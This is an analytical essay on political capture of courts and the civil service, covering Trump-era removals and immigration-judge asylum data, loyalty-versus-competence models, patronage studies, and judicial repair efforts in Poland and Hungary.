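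In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. These officers supervise the lawyers who advise commanders on whether an order is legal. A federal statute forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with their independent advice, but it does not stop a president from removing them. Hegseth said he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". The announcement covered only three posts, but every junior military lawyer could infer from it which advice was welcome.

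### The Schedule Policy/Career order

Officials who are fired unlawfully may sue. A government can avoid many of these lawsuits by first removing their legal protection against dismissal. Trump tried this in October 2020 by creating Schedule F, a category of federal job without that protection. Joe Biden cancelled it, and Trump revived it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career, with plans to move about 50,000 employees into it.

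On 3 June 2026, Trump signed *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, an order that moved about 8,000 federal employees into Schedule Policy/Career and gave agencies seven days to tell them. These employees can no longer appeal a suspension, demotion or firing to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears federal employment disputes (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). The order also requires agencies, which can now dismiss these employees easily, to set aside a separate bonus pool to reward them.

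The legal scholar Nick Bednar, a critic of the policy, turned the order's 229-page appendix into a dataset. The appendix lists more than 4,800 positions, some held by several people, and the administration says 97 per cent are at or above the top grade of the ordinary pay scale. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), he found 137 of the positions in the president's budget office, which has 518 employees, but only 81 in the Department of Agriculture, which has more than 74,000. Many of the jobs involve procurement, budgets or personnel, and some belong to epidemiologists and doctors at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose role in making policy is unclear.

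Bednar suspects that the administration kept the first list short to win in court with its clearest cases and will add more people later, which is plausible given the original figure of 50,000. Unions and other groups have sued, arguing that the order takes away employees' tenure without notice or a hearing. In July, *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* (Wagner, 2026) reported that scant public documentation made it hard to determine the order's scope.

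Employees who can still appeal when the president fires them must often appeal to people he can also fire. Trump removed the only Democrat on the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears these appeals, and the Supreme Court let an appeals court ruling in his favour stand. The administration then moved the lawyers who draft the board's decisions into Schedule Policy/Career. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth conclude in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (2026) that employees no longer get an impartial hearing from the board.

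### Trump v. Slaughter and the "Article II" firings

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump alleged none of these. The Supreme Court had upheld the same protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

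On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that voters can hold a president responsible for how officials use that power only if the president can dismiss them. He added that Congress and the courts may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". Within ten days Trump had used the ruling to remove the last three members of the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections. Two were Democrats, and the third, a Republican, was allowed to resign.

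The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. Trump had tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the justices voted five to four to reject the government's request to remove her while her lawsuit continued, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In *Slaughter*, the Court had linked the Federal Reserve to two early national banks that presidents never fully controlled. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the rulings, as quoted by Talking Points Memo. Her objection is hard to answer because the Federal Reserve also enforces rules against private banks, which is the kind of work the Court treated as executive in *Slaughter*.

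*Slaughter* concerned people at the head of an agency. The administration claims a similar power over officials much further down, and has fired some of them citing only Article II. Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor and the daughter of James Comey, was fired this way in July 2025, according to the news site NOTUS.

Lower courts have mostly rejected the claim. They rely on *United States v. Perkins*, an 1886 decision that let Congress limit the removal of "inferior officers", who exercise significant authority under a superior's supervision. In July 2026 Judge Michael Nachmanoff applied it in favour of Mary Comans, the fired finance chief of the federal disaster agency. In October Judge Jesse Furman ruled that "Article II" firings violated both the separation of powers and civil service law. He warned that the government's theory would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional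 system (quoted in Wagner 2026, *Judge*).

The Merit Systems Protection Board sided with the government in a case about two immigration judges, holding that it cannot review the removal of inferior officers under Article II. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that supervises the board, agreed in June 2026 to have all its judges consider the case, Law360 reported in *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*. The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether *Perkins* remains good law after *Slaughter*.

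### Immigration judges as a measured case

It is usually hard to measure how a purge changes decisions, because few officials leave a record that researchers can count. American immigration judges, who decide whether people may stay in the country, are an exception because the government publishes data on their cases. Regulations require them to use independent judgment, but they work for the Justice Department, and replacing them with more compliant people is a form of capture.

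Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations expert on judicial independence, counts at least 130 judges dismissed from a bench of at least 721 between January 2025 and June 2026. The dismissal emails usually arrived on a Friday afternoon, cited Article II and gave no individual reason. In *Key Trump Deportation Strategies*, she also compares judges hired in two groups in 2023. Of the 24 dismissed judges with asylum data, 14 had granted asylum more often than both the national average and their own court's average. Of the 20 who remained, 15 had granted it less often than both. The dismissed judges were also more likely to have worked for immigrants before becoming judges.

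Many other immigration judges resigned. *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), by TRAC, a research group that tracks government records, counts 279 firings and resignations over two fiscal years, about 38 per cent of the judges previously on the bench. Under Biden, an average of 5 per cent left each year.

The Justice Department advertised for "deportation judges" to replace them. The Pentagon authorised up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary judges for renewable six-month terms, although far fewer have joined. Military judges ordered removal in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for other judges, according to early Associated Press figures quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*. The administration fired one military lawyer, Christopher Day, after five weeks in which he granted asylum far more often than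 the other temporary judges.

The next table combines TRAC's national rates with a New York Times analysis of groups of judges, which the Miami Herald republished as *Immigration judges are purged as Trump speeds deportations*. The Times figures run to February 2026, and the two sources count cases somewhat differently.

| Judges | Share of asylum claims granted |
|---|---|
| All judges, earlier in Biden's term | Over 50% |
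| All judges, end of Biden's term | 32% |
| Judges fired under Trump, before they left | 46% |
| Judges who stayed | 15% |
| Judges hired under Trump | About 6% |
| All judges, June 2026 | 5.5% |

By a rough calculation, changes in personnel could explain less than half of the fall in the grant rate from 32 to 5.5 per cent. The fired judges made up about 18 per cent of the bench. If they had stayed and all judges had decided equal numbers of cases, the figures in the table imply an overall grant rate of about 21 per cent. By fiscal year 2026, only 43 per cent of the judges deciding asylum cases had served before Trump took office. Combining their grant rate with the new judges' 6 per cent gives an overall rate of about 10 per cent, a drop of 11 points.

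Even this probably overstates the effect, because the fired judges' rate comes from earlier months, when other judges also granted more claims, and because many of the new judges had decided few cases. So much of the decline must have come from judges who kept their jobs, or from changes in the law and in the cases being heard.

TRAC found 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points. Part of that increase came before Trump returned to office, because grant rates had been falling since about 2022. Changes in who applies also affect grant rates, but the Times still found broad declines in those rates after adjusting for nationality, date of entry and detention.

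New rules are another cause. The Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026), a post on an immigration lawyer's blog, describes a rapid series of regulations and precedents that make asylum harder to win. We cannot tell from the statistics whether a judge who follows a stricter precedent does so out of duty or fear.

But there is direct evidence that judges are afraid. In June 2025 the head of the immigration courts warned that judges who showed bias, particularly against the government, could face discipline. One judge told the Times that judges had to inform a supervisor every time they granted bond. Holly D'Andrea, a judge appointed in Trump's first term who leads the judges' union, said that "all of us are looking over our shoulders".

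The Justice Department replies that many people who entered under Biden had no legitimate claim to asylum, and that it is repairing a broken system. It can cite a backlog of more than 3 million cases, which fell in 2025 for the first time in at least two decades. The firings temporarily slowed asylum decisions, which dropped to about 8,800 a month in late 2025, then rose above 14,000 in June 2026 after the department hired hundreds of judges. Biden had also fired judges appointed by his predecessor, including at least six in 2022, but nobody had done so on this scale.

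Some of the fired judges are suing, including Tania Nemer. The administration removed her while she was on the bench, 15 days after Trump's inauguration. On 1 December 2026 a federal judge let her claims of discrimination and political retaliation go ahead. The court concluded that Article II does not give the government "free rein" to violate anti-discrimination law and the First Amendment (Naham 2026, *Trump cannot simply fire 'all recently hired female immigration judges nationwide'*).

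### The case for presidential control

The administration makes the familiar democratic argument that unelected officials should not be able to stall a president's programme and keep their jobs. In the June 2026 order, it also makes the practical complaint that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a seriously poor performer. The White House promises in a fact sheet, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Unions condemn Trump order making federal workers 'at-will' employees*, that agencies will decide on removals "without regard to political affiliation".

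Even The UnPopulist, a magazine critical of Trump, sees "a certain logic" in presidential control and notes that Franklin Roosevelt wanted the same power in the 1930s. It also agrees that American government has become too constrained to act. But it argues that a modern executive is so large that it needs a separation of powers inside it, to protect people who know how to handle an epidemic or a financial crisis, because the official at the top rarely does.

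In *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Scholars*, filed with the Federal Circuit, Fisk, Rosenblum and Shaw (2026) argue that protecting civil servants makes presidents stronger. They say the presidents who introduced the protections wanted a more capable government and succeeded in creating one.

Baker and colleagues answer the democratic argument more directly, with a narrower point. They argue that the president doesn't need the power to fire career officials at will to have the final say on policy, because a superior can already overrule an inferior officer and the president can dismiss the superior. This is convincing for formal decisions, but less so for officials who quietly delay work or withhold information.

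The argument for presidential control is stronger for some posts than others. Someone who drafts the president's budget should follow the president's priorities. An immigration judge decides whether a particular person faces persecution, and the answer should not depend on who won the election. Epidemiologists and the lawyers who draft rulings on other people's dismissals also need to be free to reach conclusions the president may dislike.

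The difficulty of removing bad employees is a reason to speed up appeals, with short deadlines and an independent decision-maker. An agency could then dismiss a budget analyst for poor work within weeks, and an analyst who was really fired for refusing to falsify a figure could still prove it. The administration's rules removed the appeal instead, so employees must rely on the agency that fired them to keep the promise not to dismiss people for their political affiliation.

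## Why loyal replacements were hard to find and keep

After the Trump administration fired immigration judges, asylum decisions slowed until the Justice Department hired hundreds of new judges. Every method of removing a gatekeeper leads to a similar problem, because someone still has to do the work, and that person may do it badly, refuse or change sides. Peru's treason courts needed army officers to act as judges, a packed court needs lawyers to fill its new seats, and even after juries were abolished in Northern Ireland, a judge still had to reach the verdict.

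### The ruler and the vizier

Rulers who choose officials for loyalty tend to get less able ones. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this loyalty-competence trade-off in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (a vizier was a chief minister in many Muslim states). Gehlbach, a political scientist, describes theirs as the first model of the trade-off.

The model has a ruler, a vizier who protects the ruler, and an enemy who wants to take power. The ruler first decides how able a vizier to appoint. The enemy then offers the vizier a reward for joining a plot. An able vizier is better at judging whether the enemy is strong enough to win. The vizier decides whether to join, and a ruler who survives punishes a vizier who took part.

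In this model, able viziers are no less honest than mediocre ones, but they are more dangerous because they can tell when betrayal is safe. Mediocre viziers have more reason to stay loyal because they lack this judgment.

In a hypothetical case, half of all plots would succeed with the vizier's help, and none would without it. Staying loyal is worth 10 to the vizier, joining a successful plot is worth 20, and joining a failed one is worth −20. A mediocre vizier can only guess a plot's chances, while an able one judges them correctly nine times in ten. When a plot looks strong to the able vizier, joining it is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16, more than the 10 for staying loyal.

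| | Mediocre vizier | Able vizier |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of joining a plot that looks strong | 0 | 16 |
| Decision | Always stays loyal | Joins if the plot looks strong |
| Chance that a plot removes the ruler | 0% | 45% |
| Value to the ruler of a year in power | 80 | 100 |

If losing power is worth zero to the ruler, the able vizier is the better choice as long as the chance of a plot that year is below about 44 per cent. But a ruler who has jailed and killed opponents may expect the same treatment after losing power. If that makes losing power worth −300, the threshold falls to about 11 per cent. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces the threat to the ruler but makes losing power worse, so the ruler puts more weight on loyalty. The ruler then has fewer competent people around to prevent a disastrous decision.

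Harsher punishment does not easily solve the problem. In the invented case, any penalty deters the mediocre vizier, but the penalty must exceed 80 to deter the able one, who expects to escape it. Higher pay may not work either, because the enemy can also raise the bribe, and a ruler who falls cannot pay the promised reward.

Sonin later called this a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but can't make precise forecasts. The model also fits a security chief better than a judge, who rarely gets the chance to join a coup. Later theories cover quieter forms of disloyalty. In Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), subordinates choose how loyal to be based partly on their prospects elsewhere. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that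 a competent army can betray a ruler by failing to stop an uprising, because it expects to survive under the next government. A respected judge or prosecutor may expect the same.

### Measuring the cost of patronage

Few dictatorships publish data on how well their officials perform, so the best measurements come from other governments that gave jobs to friends or supporters. Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, studied 456 governors in 70 British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930 the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London, could appoint governors at will. Xu counted a governor as connected if he shared ancestors, aristocratic rank or an elite school or university with the Secretary of State.

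Governors served six-year terms, but the minister changed about every three years. Xu could therefore compare the same governor in the same colony under a minister he was connected to and under one he wasn't. Connected governors raised 4 per cent less revenue a year, although London expected colonies to fund themselves. They also got jobs with salaries about 10 per cent higher. Both gaps disappeared after 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments.

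The revenue comparison follows the same person, so it cannot reflect a difference in ability. Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage* reports that connected governors granted more tax exemptions, mainly to the settler elite. They apparently expected a friendly minister to overlook the exemptions.

Studies of Brazil give better evidence on who gets public jobs. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) followed about two million local candidates and campaign donors from 1997 to 2014. It compared supporters of parties that narrowly won mayoral elections with supporters of parties that narrowly lost, since luck largely decides such close races. About 22.5 per cent of the losers' supporters had public jobs, and backing the winner raised the chance of having one by 10.5 percentage points.

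Colonnelli and colleagues found that the least able supporters gained most, using earlier private-sector earnings as one measure of ability. Among candidates, their party's victory raised the chance of a public job by 15.4 percentage points for the lowest-earning third but only 9.5 points for the highest-earning third. This measure covers only the 27 per cent of candidates who had worked in the private sector before the election, but education gave a similar result for jobs that require a university degree. Many supporters soon lost their public jobs if their party lost the next election, which gave them good reason to help it stay in power.

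*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2018) used close elections in the same country to measure how a change of party affected schools. When a new party took over the town hall, the replacement rate rose by 28 percentage points for head teachers and 11 points for teachers. A year after the election, pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, about a third of the gain from successful reforms such as smaller classes. In the same towns, scores did not fall at schools outside the mayor's control, so a local recession or crime wave is an unlikely cause. A replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), reproduced the main results.

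The new head teachers had less experience and the new teachers had less education, but this explained only part of the fall. Staff also reported less training and less cooperation within their schools. Replacing many people at once therefore does harm even if the newcomers are as good as the people they replace.

*How Patronage Delivers* (Toral 2023) found that political connections can also improve performance. Brazilian head teachers who owed their jobs to politicians became less effective at raising pupils' scores after losing their connections. Those who met a target for pupils' learning were more likely to keep their posts. Toral argues that politicians can more easily supervise, reward and trust people they have chosen.

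This result is closer to Xu's than it looks, because a mayor can visit a school across town, while a minister in London could hardly check what a governor was doing in the Caribbean. Loyalty seems to help when the patron wants good results and can see them. Toral acknowledges that the same closeness makes it easier for corrupt politicians to misuse officials, and a ruler who captures a court wants this kind of control.

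The measured losses are also fairly small, and many rulers would accept slightly lower revenue or test scores in return for obedience. The damage can be much greater when a government replaces a large part of a profession at once.

### Turkey's new judges

By 2020 Turkey had recruited at least 9,323 judges and prosecutors to refill the courts it purged after the failed coup of 2016, according to Reuters' *How Turkey's courts turned on Erdogan's foes* (2020). By then, at least 45 per cent of the country's roughly 21,000 judges and prosecutors had three years' experience or less. They had far more work, because the authorities had investigated more than half a million people since the coup attempt.

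Hakkı Köylü, a member of President Erdoğan's own party who chaired parliament's justice commission, told Reuters that some judges and prosecutors had started work without adequate training. He hoped higher courts would correct their mistakes. But İsmail Rüştü Cirit, the president of the highest appeals court, said his court was also receiving judges with less than five years' experience, and that this put the right to a fair trial at risk. A commercial lawyer said a young judge had decided a simple debt case without difficulty but then asked her to help write the verdict.

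In Diyarbakır, 16 judges took turns on a three-judge panel that tried two Kurdish politicians, Gültan Kışanak and Sebahat Tuncel, in about a dozen sessions. Their lawyer had to summarise thousands of pages again for each new group. The court convicted both women. Officials call such changes of judges routine, but lawyers told Reuters they believe the government uses them to control the courts.

These judges are inexperienced but not necessarily incompetent, and nobody has measured their errors the way economists measured Brazilian test scores. Their inexperience could even suit the government, because a new judge has little reputation to rely on and may be easier to pressure. But the same judges also decide debt and divorce cases, where the government gains nothing from a bad ruling.

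### Appointees who ruled against their leader

Even a well-chosen appointee may later refuse. In three major US Supreme Court cases, justices voted against the president who had appointed them.

| Case | President | Vote against the president | How the president's own appointees voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) | Harry Truman | 6–3 | 2 against, 2 for |
| *United States v. Nixon* (1974) | Richard Nixon | 8–0 | 3 against; a fourth did not take part |
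| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | Donald Trump | 6–3 | 2 against, 1 for |

Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Democratic presidents had appointed every justice, as the Daily Herald recalled after the tariff ruling. Nixon refused to hand over tape recordings to a prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and resigned about two weeks after the Court ruled against him.

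Two of Trump's three Supreme Court appointees, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, voted against him in the tariff case, while the third, Brett Kavanaugh, dissented. Trump would have won 5–4 if Gorsuch and Barrett had sided with him. He accused the majority of disloyalty and later wrote that justices could be "loyal to the person that appointed them", according to Raw Story's *Trump threatens the Supreme Court*. He also wrote that he should be the one wanting to pack the Court.

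These examples show that appointees can defect, but not how often they do. The Court gave Trump much of what he wanted that year, including the power to fire the heads of independent agencies. Michigan Public (2026) judged at the end of the term that the Court had expanded presidential power overall, despite Trump's defeats on tariffs and birthright citizenship. Judges chosen for their beliefs will usually rule as those beliefs imply, which can mean ruling against the president who chose them.

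The justices could vote as they did partly because they serve for life and can be removed only by a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Two Turkish judges, Metin Özçelik and Mustafa Başer, had no such security in April 2015, when they tried to free a broadcasting executive and dozens of police officers whom the government linked to Fethullah Gülen. The prime minister denounced them the next day. Turkey's judicial council suspended both judges and apologised for being a day late (Human Rights Watch 2015), and they were in jail by the end of that week.

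Judges without secure tenure may obey a ruler for years and then turn against him when he is about to fall and most needs their support. Among more than 7,500 individual votes by Argentine Supreme Court justices between 1976 and 1995, votes against the government clustered near the end of weak governments, both military and elected. Argentine rulers often replaced the court they inherited, so a justice who expected a change of government had a reason to show some independence before it came. Justices were also less likely to oppose a president who controlled the legislature and could more easily enlarge the court or impeach them.

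The effect of professional reputation is harder to measure. In January 2025 the Trump administration put Danielle Sassoon, a conservative career prosecutor, in charge of the US attorney's office in Manhattan. She resigned less than a month later rather than drop corruption charges against the city's mayor, Eric Adams, and several other prosecutors also quit. Sassoon had once worked for Justice Antonin Scalia and could expect to find other work, but she may have acted as much from conscience as from concern for her reputation. Despite the refusals, a judge dismissed the case at the government's request, but he barred the government from bringing the charges again, so it could not use the threat of new charges to pressure the mayor.

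### Five limits on replacing people

Reliance on people limited rulers in five ways, some of which would matter less if software could do the work:

- **Supply.** A replacement has to be both willing and qualified. The Pentagon supplied far fewer temporary immigration judges than it had authorised.
- **Competence.** A ruler who only wants convictions can manage with poor judges, but poor tax officials reduce the money available to pay everyone else.
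- **Time.** Poland's Law and Justice party lost power after eight years with thousands of earlier appointees still in the courts.
- **Publicity.** Replacing people leaves witnesses and records. Sassoon's resignation made public an order that the government might have preferred to give quietly.
- **Renewed refusal.** The new official has the same power to refuse as the old one. Erik Siebert, the interim US attorney in Virginia who left without charging Letitia James, was the Trump administration's own choice.

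Rulers can reduce the risk that loyalists will also refuse to cooperate by giving them insecure jobs, such as acting posts or the six-month terms of the military immigration judges. But the next government can remove them just as easily. Secure tenure would keep them in place after an election, but it would also leave them free to defy the ruler who appointed them.

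## What happens when a new government tries to undo capture

Officials with secure tenure can outlast the ruler who appointed them. A new government may then face judges chosen for their loyalty to its predecessor but protected by the same laws as independent judges. They can strike down the new government's laws for years if it leaves them in place, but if it removes them, it does much the same thing as its predecessor and sets an example that a later government can cite.

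Kosař and Šipulová's *Court-Unpacking* treats doing nothing about a packed court as a serious option, since the judges' terms may end soon and some judges shift towards whoever holds power. A new government can also annul appointments, shrink the court, shorten terms, vet judges one by one or send sensitive cases elsewhere. Kosař and Šipulová distinguish repair from fresh capture using the same proportionality test they apply to any response to packing.

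Enlarging a court is fairly easy to reverse, because parliament can cut the extra seats. Replacing judges is harder to undo, especially after several years. Two of the three Polish judges who took already filled seats on the Constitutional Tribunal in 2015 later died, and the Sejm, the lower house, elected successors by the normal procedure. The successors did nothing irregular, but their seats belonged to other people. Replacement judges also decide more cases as time passes, and annulling a judge's appointment casts doubt on every divorce or debt case that judge decided.

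The Venice Commission addressed the dilemma in a March 2026 opinion on Poland. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the Commission treats tenure as a means of protecting the rule of law, so tenure can be ended early when it obstructs that purpose. The government must give clear public reasons and consult widely first. The harm to the office-holder must be proportionate, and an independent procedure must select the successor.

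### Polish repairs and the president's veto

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 with a majority in parliament but not the three-fifths of the Sejm needed to override a presidential veto. It hoped to win the presidency in 2025, but Karol Nawrocki, backed by Law and Justice, beat its candidate by about 369,000 votes.

Ministers could repair some of the damage on their own. Wójcik reports that Adam Bodnar, justice minister until July 2025, dismissed 96 court presidents and 129 vice-presidents through a procedure that sought the consent of judges in their courts. The government also stopped using the disciplinary system to suppress judges. The EU released frozen funds in 2024 based on Bodnar's plan, although none of the promised bills had become law.

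The largest problem is that about 2,700 judges, a third of the total, owe their posts or promotions to the judicial council that Law and Justice took over. Fixing this needs legislation, and in October 2025 Bodnar's successor, Waldemar Żurek, presented a draft law that would sort these judges into groups.

| Group | Approximate number | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Former trainees, assistants and clerks | 1,000 | Stay, if a reformed council approves |
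| Existing judges who won promotion | 1,200 | Return to their old posts and reapply |
| Lawyers and prosecutors from outside the courts | 400 | Return to their profession or become court clerks |
| Supreme Court judges | 55 | Lose their seats |

The Venice Commission had recommended that an independent body assess each judge. Individual assessments would be fairer to the judges, but at ten cases a week they would take more than five years. Nawrocki has signalled that he will veto any major court reform. The Council of Europe had given Poland until November 2026 to settle the judges' status.

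Żurek also offered a compromise on the council. Judges would again elect its 15 judicial members, and the disputed judges could vote and stand. Parliament passed the bill in January 2026, and Nawrocki vetoed it on 19 February. His office objected that the bill ended parliament's role in choosing members and arbitrarily excluded judges with less than ten years' experience, according to the news site Notes from Poland (2026). Nawrocki also argued that it would cast doubt on around 3,000 judges and all their rulings.

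The coalition then used Law and Justice's 2017 law, which lets the Sejm choose the council's members, and promised to elect the candidates Poland's judges preferred. *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland* (Bodnar, 2026) reports that 60 judges stood and about 60 per cent of their colleagues took part in the April vote. On 15 May the Sejm elected 13 of the judges' choices. It also elected two opposition nominees, because the law entitles each parliamentary group to at least one. One of them, Łukasz Piebiak, had designed many of the changes the coalition was trying to reverse.

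The Constitutional Tribunal had tried to stop the election three days earlier. Its order covered only the rule that lets a smaller majority elect members if no list wins three-fifths. Law and Justice boycotted the vote, so the coalition easily reached three-fifths and the order did not apply.

The new council has a much better claim to independence than the old one, and in February the Venice Commission had said that this route "could represent a step in the right direction". But its independence depends on a promise, because the 2017 law is unchanged and a later majority could use it to choose loyalists. The council also needed the Supreme Court's First President to call its first meeting. Nawrocki had just given that post to Zbigniew Kapiński, who became a Supreme Court judge through the old council. At the end of May, Bodnar could not say whether Kapiński would call the meeting. Nawrocki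 also said that he would not automatically appoint the new council's nominees.

### Two claims to the Polish tribunal

The coalition at first left vacancies on the Constitutional Tribunal unfilled. In March 2026 the Sejm elected six judges. By law, judges take office after swearing an oath before the president. President Nawrocki swore in two and refused the other four, citing doubts about their election. Those four took their oaths in parliament before a notary. When they arrived for work, the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, a former senior prosecutor close to Law and Justice, turned them away.

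In early May the European Court of Human Rights ordered the tribunal to admit the four, but the tribunal replied that the court had no authority over the matter. On 12 May the tribunal ruled that the president has no duty to administer the oath. Law and Justice members had filed that case before the Sejm chose any of the new judges. The government ignored the ruling, as it had ignored more than 70 others, Notes from Poland (2026) reported.

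By September the Sejm had elected eight judges, but Nawrocki would not swear in five of them. The last of the five was Maciej Berek, until recently one of Tusk's ministers. Nawrocki set no date for his oath and asked for documents about his legal career, according to Népszava's *Karol Nawrocki tovább blokkolja a lengyel alkotmánybíróság új tagjainak hivatalba lépését* (2026). The choice of Berek weakened the coalition's case. The coalition's own failed reform would have made politicians wait before joining the tribunal, according to Review of Democracy's *Repairing the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (2026).

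On 30 October the new judges entered the building under state protection, while riot police held back protesters. One of the five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for 30 days for obstructing the tribunal's work. She relied on a rule that the judge with the longest judicial experience takes over when the head cannot act (Jaraczewski 2026, *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*). Nawrocki cut short a trip to Senegal, entered the building and physically clashed with her.

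Four days later the eight judges held a general assembly and moved ahead with disciplinary proceedings against Święczkowski. According to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026), the meeting may have been invalid because an assembly needs two-thirds of the judges, normally ten of 15. The group's supporters excluded the two suspended leaders and the last judge in a disputed 2015 seat from the count, which reduced the total to 12 and the number needed to eight.

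Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute*, sets out both sides. The government considers the oath ceremonial and says that Święczkowski had paralysed the tribunal. Law and Justice calls the takeover a coup and argues that the judges had to take the oath before the president and gave up their seats by taking it elsewhere.

The government has the better argument about the oath, because the objection to Duda's refusals in 2015 applies equally to Nawrocki's. Its case for the takeover is weaker, because the eight judges reached a quorum only by leaving out two people whom one of them had just suspended.

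The two camps now disagree about which rulings are legally valid. On 18 November three chambers of the Supreme Court resolved that the tribunal's rulings are valid even if the government does not publish them, according to Teraz.sk's *V Poľsku platia rozsudky Ústavného súdu aj bez zverejnenia* (2026). The old council selected the judges in one of those chambers, which gives the government a reason to dismiss the resolution.

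On 4 December the eight constitutional judges voted to assign waiting cases alphabetically, so that panels can start hearing them (Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026)). This would stop the tribunal's president from picking a friendly panel. But Nawrocki and Law and Justice do not recognise these judges' authority, so they will probably reject any rulings the judges issue.

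Senators from the coalition have proposed a constitutional amendment that would end the term of every Constitutional Tribunal judge and have 15 new judges elected. It cannot pass without votes from Law and Justice. In a November poll, 30 per cent of Polish respondents favoured reforming the tribunal and choosing new members, the most popular option, while almost as many had no opinion (Rzeczpospolita's *Polacy wskazali, co zrobić z Trybunałem Konstytucyjnym. Wyniki sondażu mogą zaskakiwać* (2026)).

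### Hungary's 17th Amendment

In Hungary, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election of 12 April 2026 with enough seats to amend the constitution on its own. Parliament passed the 16th Amendment in June without public consultation, and the 17th on 13 July. The government presented them as temporary repairs until Hungary has a new constitution.

One sentence of the 17th Amendment ended the term of the president, Tamás Sulyok, the day after the amendment took effect. The amendment also set an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which ended the terms of four of the 15 judges, including the court's president, on 1 September. Other changes strengthened the courts. Constitutional judges can again review tax and budget laws and elect their own president, and the head of the Kúria must now come from a list of up to three people whom judges nominate.

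Sulyok had tried to prevent his removal. In June he asked the Constitutional Court whether an amendment could end an official's term, but seven of its judges withdrew over conflicts of interest and the court dropped the case from its agenda. He also appealed to the Venice Commission, which sent a delegation in July and planned to consider the matter in October.

The age limit invites comparison with the retirement law that Fidesz passed in 2011.

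| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who had to leave | About 274 ordinary judges, a tenth of the total | Four of 15 constitutional judges |
| Age limit | 62, down from 70 | 70, after 14 years without a limit |
| Time between the vote and the first departures | About 14 months | Seven weeks |
| Public consultation | None | Five days |
| Stated reason | Removing communist-era judges, then a uniform retirement age | Restoring the rule of law |
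| Who chooses successors | The head of a new judicial office, elected by Fidesz | A parliament in which Tisza has two-thirds |

The new age limit is easier to defend. Seventy is a normal retirement age for European judges, and it applied to Hungary's constitutional judges until 2012. Fidesz abolished it for the court it was filling with its own nominees, while forcing ordinary judges out at 62. Also, four seats on a court of 15 do not give Tisza a majority. But the 2026 amendment gave less notice than the 2011 law and, like that law, removed sitting judges and let the governing party choose their successors.

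### The argument over haste

The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that had opposed Fidesz's court reforms, accepts that the removals could be justified but objects to how the government carried them out. It reads Hungarian law as requiring at least eight days of consultation, and the government allowed five. The official explanation gave no reason for ending the four judges' terms and cited only a "serious loss of public trust" for removing Sulyok. The Committee argues that a detailed account of what each office-holder had done would make it harder for a future majority to cite 2026 as a precedent.

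Three of its lawyers, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, also criticise a rule that bars anyone who has served 12 years in parliament from running again. The rule has nothing to do with repairing the courts, and because Tisza is a new party, it will mainly exclude Tisza's opponents in the next election.

The Committee wanted parliament to go further with the Constitutional Court and end the term of every judge whom Fidesz had chosen without the opposition. It considered this test objective because no one would have to assess each judge's decisions. Its support was conditional on the opposition getting a real say in choosing the new judges. Without that condition, Tisza could fill most of the court alone.

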